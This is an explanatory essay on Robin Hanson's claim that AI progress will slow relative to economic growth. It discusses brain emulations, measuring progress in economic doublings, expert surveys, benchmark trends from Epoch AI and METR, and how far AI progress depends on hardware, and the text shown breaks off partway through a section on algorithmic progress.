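# Will AI progress slow relative to economic growth as hardware gains slow and growth depends less on innovation?

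## The argument and where it comes from

The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, has argued that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) will slow relative to economic growth, so that each doubling of the economy brings less AI progress than earlier doublings. He reasons that computer hardware will improve more slowly than in the past, and that an economy that can copy its workers will need less innovation to grow.

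The claim concerns the *relative pace* of AI, meaning AI progress per doubling of total output rather than per year. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If AI research goes ten times as fast as before while the economy grows twenty times as fast, AI makes more progress per year but half as much per doubling. Hanson expected a divergence of this kind, on a much larger scale.

Robin Hanson made the argument on his blog while defending his book *The Age of Em* (2016), which forecasts a society where computer copies of human minds do almost all the work. The slowdown was a side point in that defence, but it is also relevant to other kinds of AI, because software can do a person's job without being a copy of a person.

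### Copied minds and an economy that doubles in months

A brain emulation, or em, is a hypothetical computer model of one particular human brain. Engineers would scan the brain in microscopic detail and simulate it cell by cell. If the simulation were good enough, it would respond as the original person would and could do that person's work. No one is close to making one. In *Book Review*, a mostly admiring essay on Hanson's book, Scott Alexander (2016) pointed out that researchers were still struggling to simulate a nematode, a worm with very few neurons.

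Hanson calls the alternative to brain emulations ("ems") "usual AI", meaning software that people write or train, whether with hand-coded rules or statistics. This includes today's large language models. In 2016 he thought ems would probably come first, within about a century, and that usual AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level if it continued at its past rate.

Ems would change the economy because a firm could copy them. An employer who needs a thousand programmers could find one excellent programmer and run a thousand copies. Firms could also adjust how fast ems run. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson described ems that typically run at 1,000 times human speed and earn wages that barely cover the cost of their existence. Most of them, he said, would be copies of the best few hundred humans.

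The effect on growth depends on whether output rises through innovation or accumulation. *Innovation* means getting more output from the same inputs through new or better ways of producing things, as when a factory rearranges its production line. *Accumulation* means adding more workers, machines or computers of a known kind, as when the factory opens a second, identical line. Hanson holds that today's economy grows mainly through innovation. Accumulation is limited by a shortage of people, who take decades to raise and train however quickly firms can build machines.

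Without that shortage, the economy could grow much faster. Hanson wrote in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that a typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. If factories could also make the workers who run them, the whole economy could double in about the same time. Alexander quotes a similar estimate from *The Age of Em*, that machine shops need roughly one to three months to make a quantity of machines comparable to those they contain. An em worker is a computer plus a copied file, so a factory can make one. Hanson therefore concluded that an em economy might double every month or faster, whereas the present world economy, by his estimate, takes about fifteen years.

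Hanson measures time in *economic doublings*, the periods in which total output doubles, because years are a poor unit for comparing two economies whose growth rates differ by a factor of 180. He asks how many doublings must pass before a given event.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), rejected Hanson's monthly doubling. He said that the global economy would never double even annually, because too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks stand in the way. That is a serious objection to the picture in the book, but it weakens the claim about relative pace less. Ten doublings take ten months in Hanson's fast economy and 150 years in the present one, but the claim is about how much AI progress each doubling brings, however long it takes.

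### The objection that usual AI would follow within hours

Some readers found *The Age of Em* too strange, while others found it not strange enough. The most common complaint from the second group was that the period it describes would hardly exist. These critics said that ems, even if they came first, would build human-level AI of the usual kind almost at once, perhaps within hours, and that such a short era would not merit a book. A review on the Bayesian Investor blog, *The Age of Em* (2016), made a milder version of this criticism. The reviewer thought the most uncertain assumptions were those that make intelligence so hard to understand that ems live through many subjective centuries before anyone builds an AI from scratch.

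Hanson set out the critics' reasoning as a calculation that starts with about a thousand researchers of average quality who have worked in the field of usual AI. It then adds a million ems, each a hundred times as good as the average researcher and running at a million times human speed. Research effort would rise by a factor of a hundred billion, so work that would have taken three centuries would take a tenth of a second.

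He thought nearly every step of this was wrong. The most obvious problem is the computing required. An em running at a million times human speed needs at least a million times the computing of one at human speed, so a million of these fast ems amount to a workforce of a trillion people, more than a hundred times the number of humans alive. An em economy that began with as many workers as there are people today would have to double about seven times to contain that much labour, and then put all of it into AI research. A good part of the em era would be over by then. He also argued that extra researchers bring diminishing returns, and that fast ems would speed up many other fields along with AI.

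### The arithmetic of doublings

Hanson accepted that ems would bring usual AI sooner in calendar time. He started by assuming that the different branches of innovation keep their present speeds relative to one another. If so, whatever speeds up the economy speeds up AI research in the same proportion, and the number of economic doublings left before human-level AI doesn't change.

He took three centuries as a middling estimate of the time needed to reach human-level usual AI. If the economy doubles every fifteen years, that is 20 doublings. If ems arrive halfway there, 10 doublings remain, which would take ten months with the economy doubling monthly.

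Ten months would be a long time for the ems, though it seems to support the critics. Hanson expected a typical em to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more of subjective time into one economic doubling. (At 1,000 times human speed, an em would experience about 83 years in a month, so his figures roughly agree.) Ten doublings would then span at least ten centuries of em history, and the economy would grow about a thousandfold.

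AI progress slows relative to economic growth only once accumulation enters the argument. Suppose that half of the em economy's growth comes from making more ems and machines, and half from innovation. The economy then doubles twice in the time innovation takes to advance as far as it used to in one doubling. Hanson assumes that AI research moves in step with innovation, so it gets half as far per economic doubling as before, and the 10 remaining doublings become 20.

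| Assumption about the em era | Doublings left | Time left at one doubling a month |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps its present relative pace | 10 | 10 months |
| Half of growth comes from accumulation | 20 | 20 months |
| Ems double the relative pace of AI, with nothing pulling the other way | 5 | 5 months |

The middle row shows how much the two measures of progress can differ. Before ems, AI covers the first half of the distance in 150 years. Afterwards it covers the second half in 20 months, which is 90 times as fast, but it makes only half as much progress each time the economy doubles.

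### Four premises

Hanson also listed slower hardware gains as a drag on AI progress, and he set both drags against some possible boosts. The argument for a slowdown holds only if four things are true.

1. *AI progress depends on hardware.* Hanson wrote that progress in usual AI "seems driven in part" by progress in computers. The rest comes from elsewhere, chiefly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same AI performance from less computing.

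2. *Hardware gains will slow relative to other innovation.* He expected hardware to improve more slowly in the coming decades than in past ones, by comparison with other fields. The natural yardstick is price-performance, the number of computing operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. It differs from total compute, the whole quantity of computing that goes into some purpose, which can keep climbing while price-performance stalls, provided that somebody spends more.

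3. *Growth will depend less on innovation.* Once firms can manufacture workers, accumulation supplies a larger share of growth. Hanson called this the more important of the two drags.

4. *No offsetting boost to AI research is as large.* Ems might help AI research more than they help other work, and if they helped it enough the drags would not matter.

Premises 1 and 2 support the argument only in combination, because hardware holds AI back only if AI progress depends substantially on it and chip improvement slows. Premise 3 does not require either of them. Premise 4 is needed in every case, since the other three show only that something holds AI back, not whether something else speeds it up by more.

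Hanson granted two boosts to AI progress under premise 4. First, researchers could inspect the circuits of an emulated brain and experiment with variations on them, which might teach them how to build minds from scratch. He doubted that this would help much, and compared it to learning to program by reading other people's tangled machine code. Second, AI research runs mostly on computers and does not have to wait for crops to grow or concrete to set, so fast researchers can speed it up more than they can speed up some other fields. Making researchers cleverer in general does not count as a boost, because it would raise innovation everywhere and leave the ratio unchanged.

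He judged that the boosts together would speed up AI progress relative to the economy by less than a factor of two, while slower hardware gains and the smaller role of innovation would slow it by about a factor of two. On those numbers, AI does slow relative to the economy, but perhaps not by much. If the boosts came to a factor of 1.5, for example, the relative pace would fall to three quarters of its old level, and progress that would have taken 10 doublings of the economy would take a little more than 13.

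The estimates are also imprecise. Hanson gave a single factor of two for both drags, but in his own example accumulation accounts for all of it, and he gave no separate number for hardware. He didn't need more precision to show that the em era would be long enough to study, since even the five doublings in the bottom row of the table give the ems five centuries or more. But a modest error in either factor can reverse the answer to the narrower question of whether AI slows relative to growth.

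### The same argument without emulations

Premises 1 and 2 concern computers and AI's dependence on them. They apply to any economy in which people build AI by writing and training software, with or without ems.

Premise 3 also carries over if trained AI systems can do what workers do, because a firm can copy a trained model as easily as it could copy an em. Hanson applies his account of factories that make everything they need, including workers, to both emulations and AI like language models. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes another post in which he expects that an economy doubling every few months would run on AI, which might consist of emulations or take "more alien forms".

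Hanson's argument about ems applies imperfectly to trained AI systems. In his scenario, ems do the jobs and the economy grows, while usual AI improves separately. If trained AI systems are the workers, their improvement contributes to economic growth, so AI progress affects both sides of the ratio. Once AI systems can replace people in every job, usual AI has already reached human level, so no doublings remain before that point. The argument can still apply to the earlier period, when AI systems can do some jobs but not others, and to any improvement after human level.

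Premise 4 changes the most. There are no emulated brains to inspect, so that boost disappears. But the AI systems may do AI research themselves, and each improvement in them may make them better at it. Hanson's estimate of less than a factor of two did not cover this effect.

### Hanson's later views

Hanson does not seem to have withdrawn the claim about relative pace, but his dates for human-level AI have varied. In 2019 he told AI Impacts, a group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, that it was at least a century away and perhaps several (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*). When GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, he gave a median date of roughly 2150, was "pretty sure" that it would not happen within thirty years, and thought emulations only a bit more likely than language models to get there first. The topics of his conversation on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution included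 full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years. In 2026 a reader commenting on his blog had the impression that he had recently changed his mind about such long timelines and asked him to explain.

He has also given reasons to expect slow change that do not involve ems. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* he classes AI with steam, electricity and personal computers as a general-purpose technology, which takes decades to have a wide effect because firms must first reorganise their work around it. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* he argues that falling fertility will shrink the population and then the economy, and that innovation could stop for centuries unless cheap human-level AI arrives in time to make up for the lost workers. Without such AI, the economy would stop doubling, and AI progress could no longer be measured per doubling.

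## Measuring AI progress in doublings of the economy

### A ratio of two rates

Relative pace is the amount of AI progress in a year divided by the number of economic doublings in that year. An economy that doubles every 20 years completes a twentieth of a doubling each year, and dividing by a twentieth is the same as multiplying by 20:

*relative pace = AI progress per year × years per economic doubling*

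If the best score on an AI test rises by 10 points a year and the economy doubles every 20 years, the score rises by 200 points per doubling of the economy. Faster economic growth can lower this figure even while AI progress speeds up. For example, if the score rose by 50 points a year but the economy doubled every two years, the gain would be only 100 points per doubling.

Slower economic growth can raise the relative pace of AI progress even when AI itself is slowing. If AI progress fell from 10 points a year to 8 while the economy's doubling time rose from 20 years to 35, the relative pace would rise from 200 points per doubling to 280. In a year with no growth, the ratio is undefined. A change in relative pace is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two rates changed.

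An economy growing at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, and one growing at 5 percent doubles in about 14. Hanson's doubling time of fifteen years implies growth of 4.7 percent a year, which is faster than the world economy has grown recently.

### One ladder for every sector

Hanson pictures innovation as a ladder on which each step doubles ability, averaged over all sectors of the economy. Because he thinks today's growth comes mainly from innovation, each step also doubles output.

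Sectors can improve at different speeds, and computing has long improved faster than construction, but Hanson assumed that the ratios between their speeds stay fixed. He argued that growth rates have been steady even though a richer economy can pay for more research, which suggests that something offsets the extra resources. His possible explanation was that researchers make the easiest discoveries first.

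Relative pace then splits into two factors:

*AI progress per economic doubling = AI progress per step of innovation × steps of innovation per economic doubling*

The ladder assumption keeps the first factor constant, but slower hardware gains lower it, and a special boost to AI research would raise it. Accumulation lowers the second factor.

If neither factor changed, one could forecast future AI progress just from how much of the distance to human-level AI the last doubling or so of the economy had covered. Hanson tried to estimate this by asking people in the field.

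### Where the two to four centuries came from

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA. In 2012 he attended a conference on probabilistic methods in AI, his old specialty. He guessed afterwards, in *AI Progress Estimate*, that his area had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked experts he met at talks and workshops the same question and added their answers to the post, until he had about fifteen.

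The answers varied widely. Melanie Mitchell said 5 percent for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10 percent for knowledge representation, Claire Cardie 20 percent for natural language processing, and Aaron Dollar less than 1 percent for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction problems, such as timetabling, had passed human level before the twenty years began. Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because he thought they could otherwise look back and define areas where progress happened to be good.

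The typical answer was 5 to 10 percent of the distance in 20 years. At that rate, a field would need 200 to 400 years to cover the whole distance. Hanson has the economy doubling every fifteen years, so 20 years is one and a third doublings, and these answers imply progress of roughly 4 to 7.5 percent of the distance per doubling. His middling figure of 20 doublings for the whole distance corresponds to 5 percent per doubling.

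This calculation assumes a steady pace, but Hanson's respondents disagreed about whether progress was steady. Of the nine who commented, four reported acceleration, three a constant rate and two a slowdown. According to the table in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), everyone who reported acceleration did so in 2014 or later. Three of the four said it had happened in the few years before he asked, according to Hanson's notes. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, spread through the field in those years, and the people he asked in 2012 could not have seen much of it.

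### Four extrapolations from two surveys

In a larger 2016 survey, the group AI Impacts similarly asked machine learning researchers how long they had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the path to human-level performance it had covered in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) uses both sets of answers to estimate the years remaining until human-level AI (HLAI), dividing the years worked by the fraction covered and then subtracting the years already gone. If someone told Hanson in 2012 that the field had come 5 percent of the way in 20 years, this method gives a total of 400 years, with 380 remaining in 2012 and 372 in 2020, which is also the median for Hanson's whole group.

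| Respondents | Median years left, from 2020 | Implied date | Economic doublings, at 15 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample: about 15 experts, each with at least 20 years in a subfield | 372 | 2392 | 25 |
| 2016 survey: the 8 respondents with at least 20 years in their subfield | 142 | 2162 | 9 |
| 2016 survey: all 107 usable answers | 36 | 2056 | 2.4 |
| 2016 survey: answers about machine learning or deep learning as a whole | 32 | 2052 | 2.1 |

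The longest and shortest estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, and respondents' experience accounts for part of the gap. Hanson had asked only people with two decades in their field, so he suggested in an email that AI Impacts try the same filter. When it did, the 2016 median rose from 36 years to 142. Answers from respondents with at least ten years in their subfield implied 86 years, and answers from those with less than ten implied 24.

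Veterans may have given longer estimates because they better understood how hard the problem is. They may also have been averaging over more slow years. A researcher who entered the field in 2011 had seen only the fast period, while one who entered in 1990 had seen two slow decades first, so both could be right about their own careers. AI Impacts report that 67 percent of the 2016 respondents thought progress in their subfield was accelerating, which favours the second explanation. If that explanation is correct, the shorter estimates are better forecasts, even though the longer ones describe the past well.

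The samples also covered different kinds of work, with Hanson's including knowledge representation and analogical reasoning, which nobody in the 2016 survey named as a subfield. Neither survey deserves much weight as a forecast, since one changed answer can greatly shift a median from eight people. But Hanson's argument requires an estimate of how many doublings remain, and the estimates from these surveys range from about 2 to 25.

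### How much computing 372 years would bring

Mark Xu, writing up interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, objected that the method of extrapolating at the past rate assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep growing as it did. Over the twenty years that Hanson's first respondents looked back on, the computing available to AI researchers had grown about a thousandfold. They asked what the same trends would produce over another 372 years.

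1. The price of a computing operation had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years. In 372 years that happens 48 times, so a dollar would buy 10^48 times as much computing.
2. The world economy had been growing at about 3.5 percent a year. If spending on the largest AI training run kept its share of the economy, it would grow about 10^5 times in the same period.
3. Together these give 10^53 times as much computing for a single training run.
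4. GPT-3, the largest language model of note when they wrote, took about 10^23 operations to train. The run at the end of the 372 years would therefore use about 10^76.

That figure, 10^76 operations, is far more than Xu and Shulman's estimate of all the computation involved in the evolution of animal and human intelligence. It is also more than a conventional computer could perform with all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth, given the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. Xu and Shulman recognised that the price trend would reach physical limits long before then. They argued that evolution produced human intelligence with vastly less computation, so a forecast that AI will fall short until it has 10^76 operations must be mistaken. The estimate of 142 years is more plausible but still implies 10^43 operations, which they thought extremely high. Their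 calculation was also cautious, because it left out the rapid rise in the share of the economy spent on AI computing.

They traced the mistake to the phrase "percent of the way". If you invest one dollar at 10 percent a year, it will take about 241 years to grow to ten billion. After 217 years you will have one billion, a tenth of the goal. Reasoning as Hanson did, you would then multiply 217 by ten and expect the whole process to take about 2,170 years, nine times the true figure. In fact, the last nine billion take only 24 years. You can avoid the error by measuring progress in the number of times the money has doubled. On that scale you are a tenth of the way when you have ten dollars, after 24 years, and multiplying by ten gives roughly the right answer.

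An expert who says that a field has come 5 percent of the way could be using either scale. If the distance covered grows tenfold every twenty years, for example, a field at 5 percent will reach 50 percent in twenty years and 100 percent six years after that. Hanson's division would put 100 percent 380 years away. Xu and Shulman argued that people's sense of how far AI has come behaves like the dollars, with most of the apparent distance covered near the end. They compared it to evolution, noting that few people would call a chimpanzee 90 percent of the way to human ability, even though chimpanzees appeared after more than 99 percent of evolution's running time and have brains more than a tenth the size of ours.

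Growth in computing can also be measured per doubling of the economy, Hanson's unit. On the price trend above, a dollar buys about 90 times as much computing after fifteen years, and an economy that has doubled in that time has twice as many dollars. Each recent economic doubling therefore came with something like 180 times as much computing. When Hanson's respondents implied that AI covers about 5 percent of the distance per doubling, they were describing progress made with that 180-fold increase. An economy that doubled in a month purely by building more of the same computers would have only twice as much computing. This undermines Hanson's estimate of the distance left, but makes it easier to believe his claim that AI progress would slow relative to economic growth.

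### Whether computing is the bottleneck

One reply to Xu and Shulman is that a lack of ideas may be what limits AI progress. If nobody knows how to build a human-level mind, unlimited computing will not help, and the 10^53 figure is only the amount of computing that would accumulate while researchers looked for the answer. On this view, an estimate of several centuries reflects how long the ideas will take, and the absurd quantity of computing is not evidence against it.

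The reply is coherent, but it doesn't fit well with the rest of Hanson's position. He has suggested that better algorithms come largely from better hardware, because faster machines let researchers test ideas they couldn't test before. The first premise of the slowdown argument also relies on hardware. If computing matters a great deal, centuries of growth in computing power at past rates would be far more than enough. Under that premise AI depends only partly on hardware, which leaves Hanson some room, but the more it depends on hardware, the harder his estimate of centuries is to defend.

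He could drop his estimate that human-level AI is centuries away and still claim that AI progress will slow relative to economic growth. Progress per doubling of the economy could halve whether 20 doublings remain or two. With only two left, though, the slowdown would matter less, because the em economy would need only a few extra months to reach human-level AI.

### Two measures of recent progress

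Nobody can directly measure what percentage of the distance to human-level AI we have covered. But two groups track what the best models can do on a consistent scale, and both records are now long enough to compare with Hanson's forecast.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines each AI model's scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single number called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses dozens of benchmarks and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark by finding the values that best reproduce the scores. The index can therefore compare two models even if they have no benchmarks in common. GPT-4 scored about 126 on its release in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 about 162 in June 2026.

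Epoch AI draws one trend line through the ten models that set records between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which rises by 6 points a year. It draws another through 13 record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. That line begins with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year. The 5 November 2026 update of Epoch's *Trends in AI* still gives the rate as 14 points a year.

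METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress in human working time. Its staff record how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, with faster doubling in the later part of that period.

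METR revised the measure on 20 November 2026 because the best models could already do most of the old tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that would take people far longer and others with no single right answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons had been doubling about every four months, and some abilities have kept improving exponentially since. Models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

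Estimates of individual models' horizons are uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces figures from METR's earlier set of tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of about 4.9 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has one of about 17.4 hours. These estimates imply that the horizon doubled almost twice in five months, but the 95 percent confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so they are not enough to tell whether the trend has steepened again. The horizon also depends on the required success rate. At 80 percent, the same two models have horizons of about 49 minutes and 3.1 hours.

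### Testing for acceleration

People easily see bends in noisy curves, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for them formally in four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined score on mathematics benchmarks, and a score on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to only the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

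On three of the four measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted better than a single line. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not say exactly how fast progress had become. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch offered two explanations. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained models for those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

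The first explanation points to a limit of the other three measures, which consist mostly of mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Companies have put a lot of effort into training models on such problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers automatically. AI progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check, and METR's results on judgment are consistent with this.

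Over the same period, researchers replaced easy benchmarks with harder ones that emphasize long chains of reasoning. If the newer tests separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady improvement could look like an acceleration on several measures at once. Agreement between the index and the time horizon is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measures would be. The date of the acceleration is also uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI placed a 90 percent acceleration of the index in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and a 40 percent acceleration of METR's horizons in October.

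Progress at Anthropic may have sped up again since then. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The historical baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it falls almost entirely within the fast period (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

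A doubling at Anthropic is compatible with Epoch's unchanged 14 points a year, because Epoch's line tracks the best model from any company. When Claude Mythos Preview came out in the spring, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the index, while outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's version. He added that Anthropic had been behind on the index and might have just caught up. The rate since reasoning models appeared is the safer figure for the field as a whole.

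### The same years in economic growth

Economic growth, the other half of the ratio, barely changed. The International Monetary Fund estimates that world output grew 3 to 3.5 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. US output grew 2.9 percent in 2023, 2.8 percent in 2024 and a little over 2 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Full-year figures for 2026 do not exist yet.

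The table converts Epoch's two trends into points per economic doubling, using round growth rates for the whole period.

| Economy | Growth per year | Doubling time | Index points per doubling, before reasoning models | Index points per doubling, since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3.3% | 21 years | about 130 | about 300 |
| United States | 2.5% | 28 years | about 170 | about 390 |

These figures are rates, not a forecast that the index will rise by 300 points over the next two decades. In either row, the pace relative to economic growth has increased by a factor of about 2.3. METR's measure also shows an increase. A time horizon that doubles every 196 days doubles about 40 times in the time the world economy takes to double once, and one that doubles every four months doubles about 64 times.

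Errors in the growth figures cannot change this result. The index's yearly gain rose from 6 points to 14, so relative pace would have stayed level only if world growth had risen from 3.3 percent a year to nearly 8 percent, and nothing close to that happened.

### What an arbitrary scale can and cannot settle

The scale of the numbers in the table is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but could just as easily have chosen 13 and 15. A model that scores 160 is not a third better than one that scores 120. Comparing two slopes on the same index avoids this problem, because a slope of 14 is 2.3 times a slope of 6 whatever the units. But the comparison still assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point near the bottom. That assumption comes from the shape of the curve Epoch uses to relate ability to test scores, and no measurement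 establishes it.

Time horizons have a natural unit, but they raise the same problem. In METR's data, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, had one of 12 hours. Counted in hours, those three months brought more progress than all of AI's history before them, which is hard to believe. Counting in doublings is more sensible, but doublings are not equal steps either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling is an equal step. It finds that among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

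This correction probably strengthens the case for acceleration. The best models crossed the easy range between GPT-4 in 2023 and the first reasoning models in late 2024, so part of the earlier growth in time horizons was easier to achieve. Growth has been faster since then, even though each doubling has been harder.

AI progress can also be measured in money, an existing scale that economists already use to measure growth. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Revenue depends on prices and the speed of adoption as well as product quality, and companies that start small can grow at rates they will not sustain. Still, like the two technical measures, revenue shows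 AI advancing faster than the rest of the economy, by a margin that has widened each year.

### What the record tests

Recent progress in AI refutes the baseline of two to four centuries. From 2016 to 2026, the world economy grew by a little under half a doubling. If AI covered 5 percent of the distance to human level per doubling, it should have covered about 2 percent in that time, or 3 percent with Hanson's faster doublings. During those years, language models went from producing a few coherent sentences to succeeding about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two working days. The baseline is more plausible for robotics, where one of Hanson's respondents reported less than 1 percent progress and where neither Epoch's index nor METR's tasks provide much evidence.

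It also counts against the assumption that each sector progresses at a fixed speed relative to the others. Within about two years, AI more than doubled its speed relative to the average sector, while overall growth did not change. The assumption can describe a few decades in which relative speeds changed little, but it didn't predict the decade that followed.

Hanson expected relative pace to fall once hardware gains slowed and copied workers drove growth, but these conditions have not yet been fully met. World economic growth of 3 percent a year shows no sign of being driven by copied workers. Growth in the computing used for AI has not slowed either. Epoch AI find that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, more because of rising spending than better chips. AI has therefore received much more computing per economic doubling than in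 the period Hanson's respondents described, so his first premise implies a rise in relative pace.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much a slowdown in computing might delay AI progress. It combines a model of time horizons with OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing to 2030, which show slower growth than in the past. In this scenario, AI that can do month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delays are longer for harder tasks and for higher reliability. The study presents the scenario as mainly illustrative, but if economic growth did not change, a four-year delay would be the kind of slowdown relative to the economy that Hanson predicted, caused by hardware alone.

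Such a fall would start from a higher level than he assumed. He estimated that the two drags together would reduce progress per doubling of the world economy by a factor of two. From the pace since 2024, that would cut the index's gain from about 300 points per doubling to about 150, still slightly more than before reasoning models.

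## How far AI progress depends on hardware

### Hanson's puzzle about algorithms

In a 2013 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson found it puzzling that algorithms, the methods computers use to solve problems, seemed to have improved at a rate within a factor of two of hardware's. Hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, so a dollar bought roughly 40 percent more computing each year. Hardly anything else in wide use had improved so fast.

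He found this odd because hardware and algorithms come from very different kinds of work. Huge companies make chips, using a lot of coordination and internal research, while many small groups make algorithms, mostly by copying one another and focusing on their own problems.

Hanson quoted findings from a report Katja Grace was writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Her estimates for chess programs were noisy but consistent with hardware supplying about half of four decades of progress. Go programs showed a similar split over three decades. Various physics simulations did too, although she had picked those because their software had improved. In another of Hanson's examples, a production-planning calculation became 43 million times faster in 15 years. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms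 a factor of 43,000. Because these factors multiply, it is fairer to compare them in orders of magnitude, about 3 for processors and 4.6 for algorithms.

Hanson considered several explanations for the link between hardware and algorithm gains. Perhaps digital technologies improve quickly in general, both fields benefit from better software tools, or better algorithms make better chips possible. He preferred the explanation that hardware gains drive algorithm gains. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of them hard to explore on existing machines. As machines improve, researchers can try more ideas and find some that work. He later added a variant in which people already know the better algorithms but can't use them yet, because the overheads are too large for small machines.

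If either version is right, Grace's figure of one half understates the role of hardware, because the half that came from algorithms also depended on hardware. Hanson expected hardware gains to slow substantially once chips ran into limits on power, and he predicted that gains in algorithms would then slow by a comparable amount.

In the era of language models, algorithms and hardware still improve at roughly similar rates, but only if hardware is measured by total compute rather than price-performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls, ranging from about threefold to fourfold a year. The total compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, while price-performance has risen by only about a third a year. So if hardware drives algorithmic progress in AI, it must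 do so through total compute, which has grown mostly because of increased spending. That makes sense, since a company that buys ten times as many chips can test ten times as many ideas even if the chips are no better.

### Three kinds of dependence

AI progress can depend on hardware because larger models, which take more computing to train, perform better. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models with the same method on the same text, but they range from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* compares models within this family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family to measure the effect of extra training compute when the algorithm stays the same. It finds that ten times as much compute makes the time horizon, the length of tasks a model can complete as measured by how long they take people, about 2.8 times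 as long.

Researchers also need computing for experiments. To test a new training method, they train one model with it and another without it, usually at several sizes. These experiments add up to a lot of computing. The same study assumes that OpenAI's training runs take only a tenth of its research computing.

Finally, some methods save much computing only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. A mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parts for each word, might save 10 percent of the computing in a run of 10^20 operations but 75 percent in a run of 10^25. Growth in computing would make the same method more valuable.

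If computing power stopped growing, models would immediately stop getting larger. Experiments would continue at the same rate, and researchers would keep making discoveries, though perhaps fewer each year as the easier ideas ran out. Methods that depend on scale would keep their existing advantage but would not gain more.

### Methods that pay off at scale

The best evidence on scale-dependent methods comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with an earlier estimate that algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible. Both the estimate and their work concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

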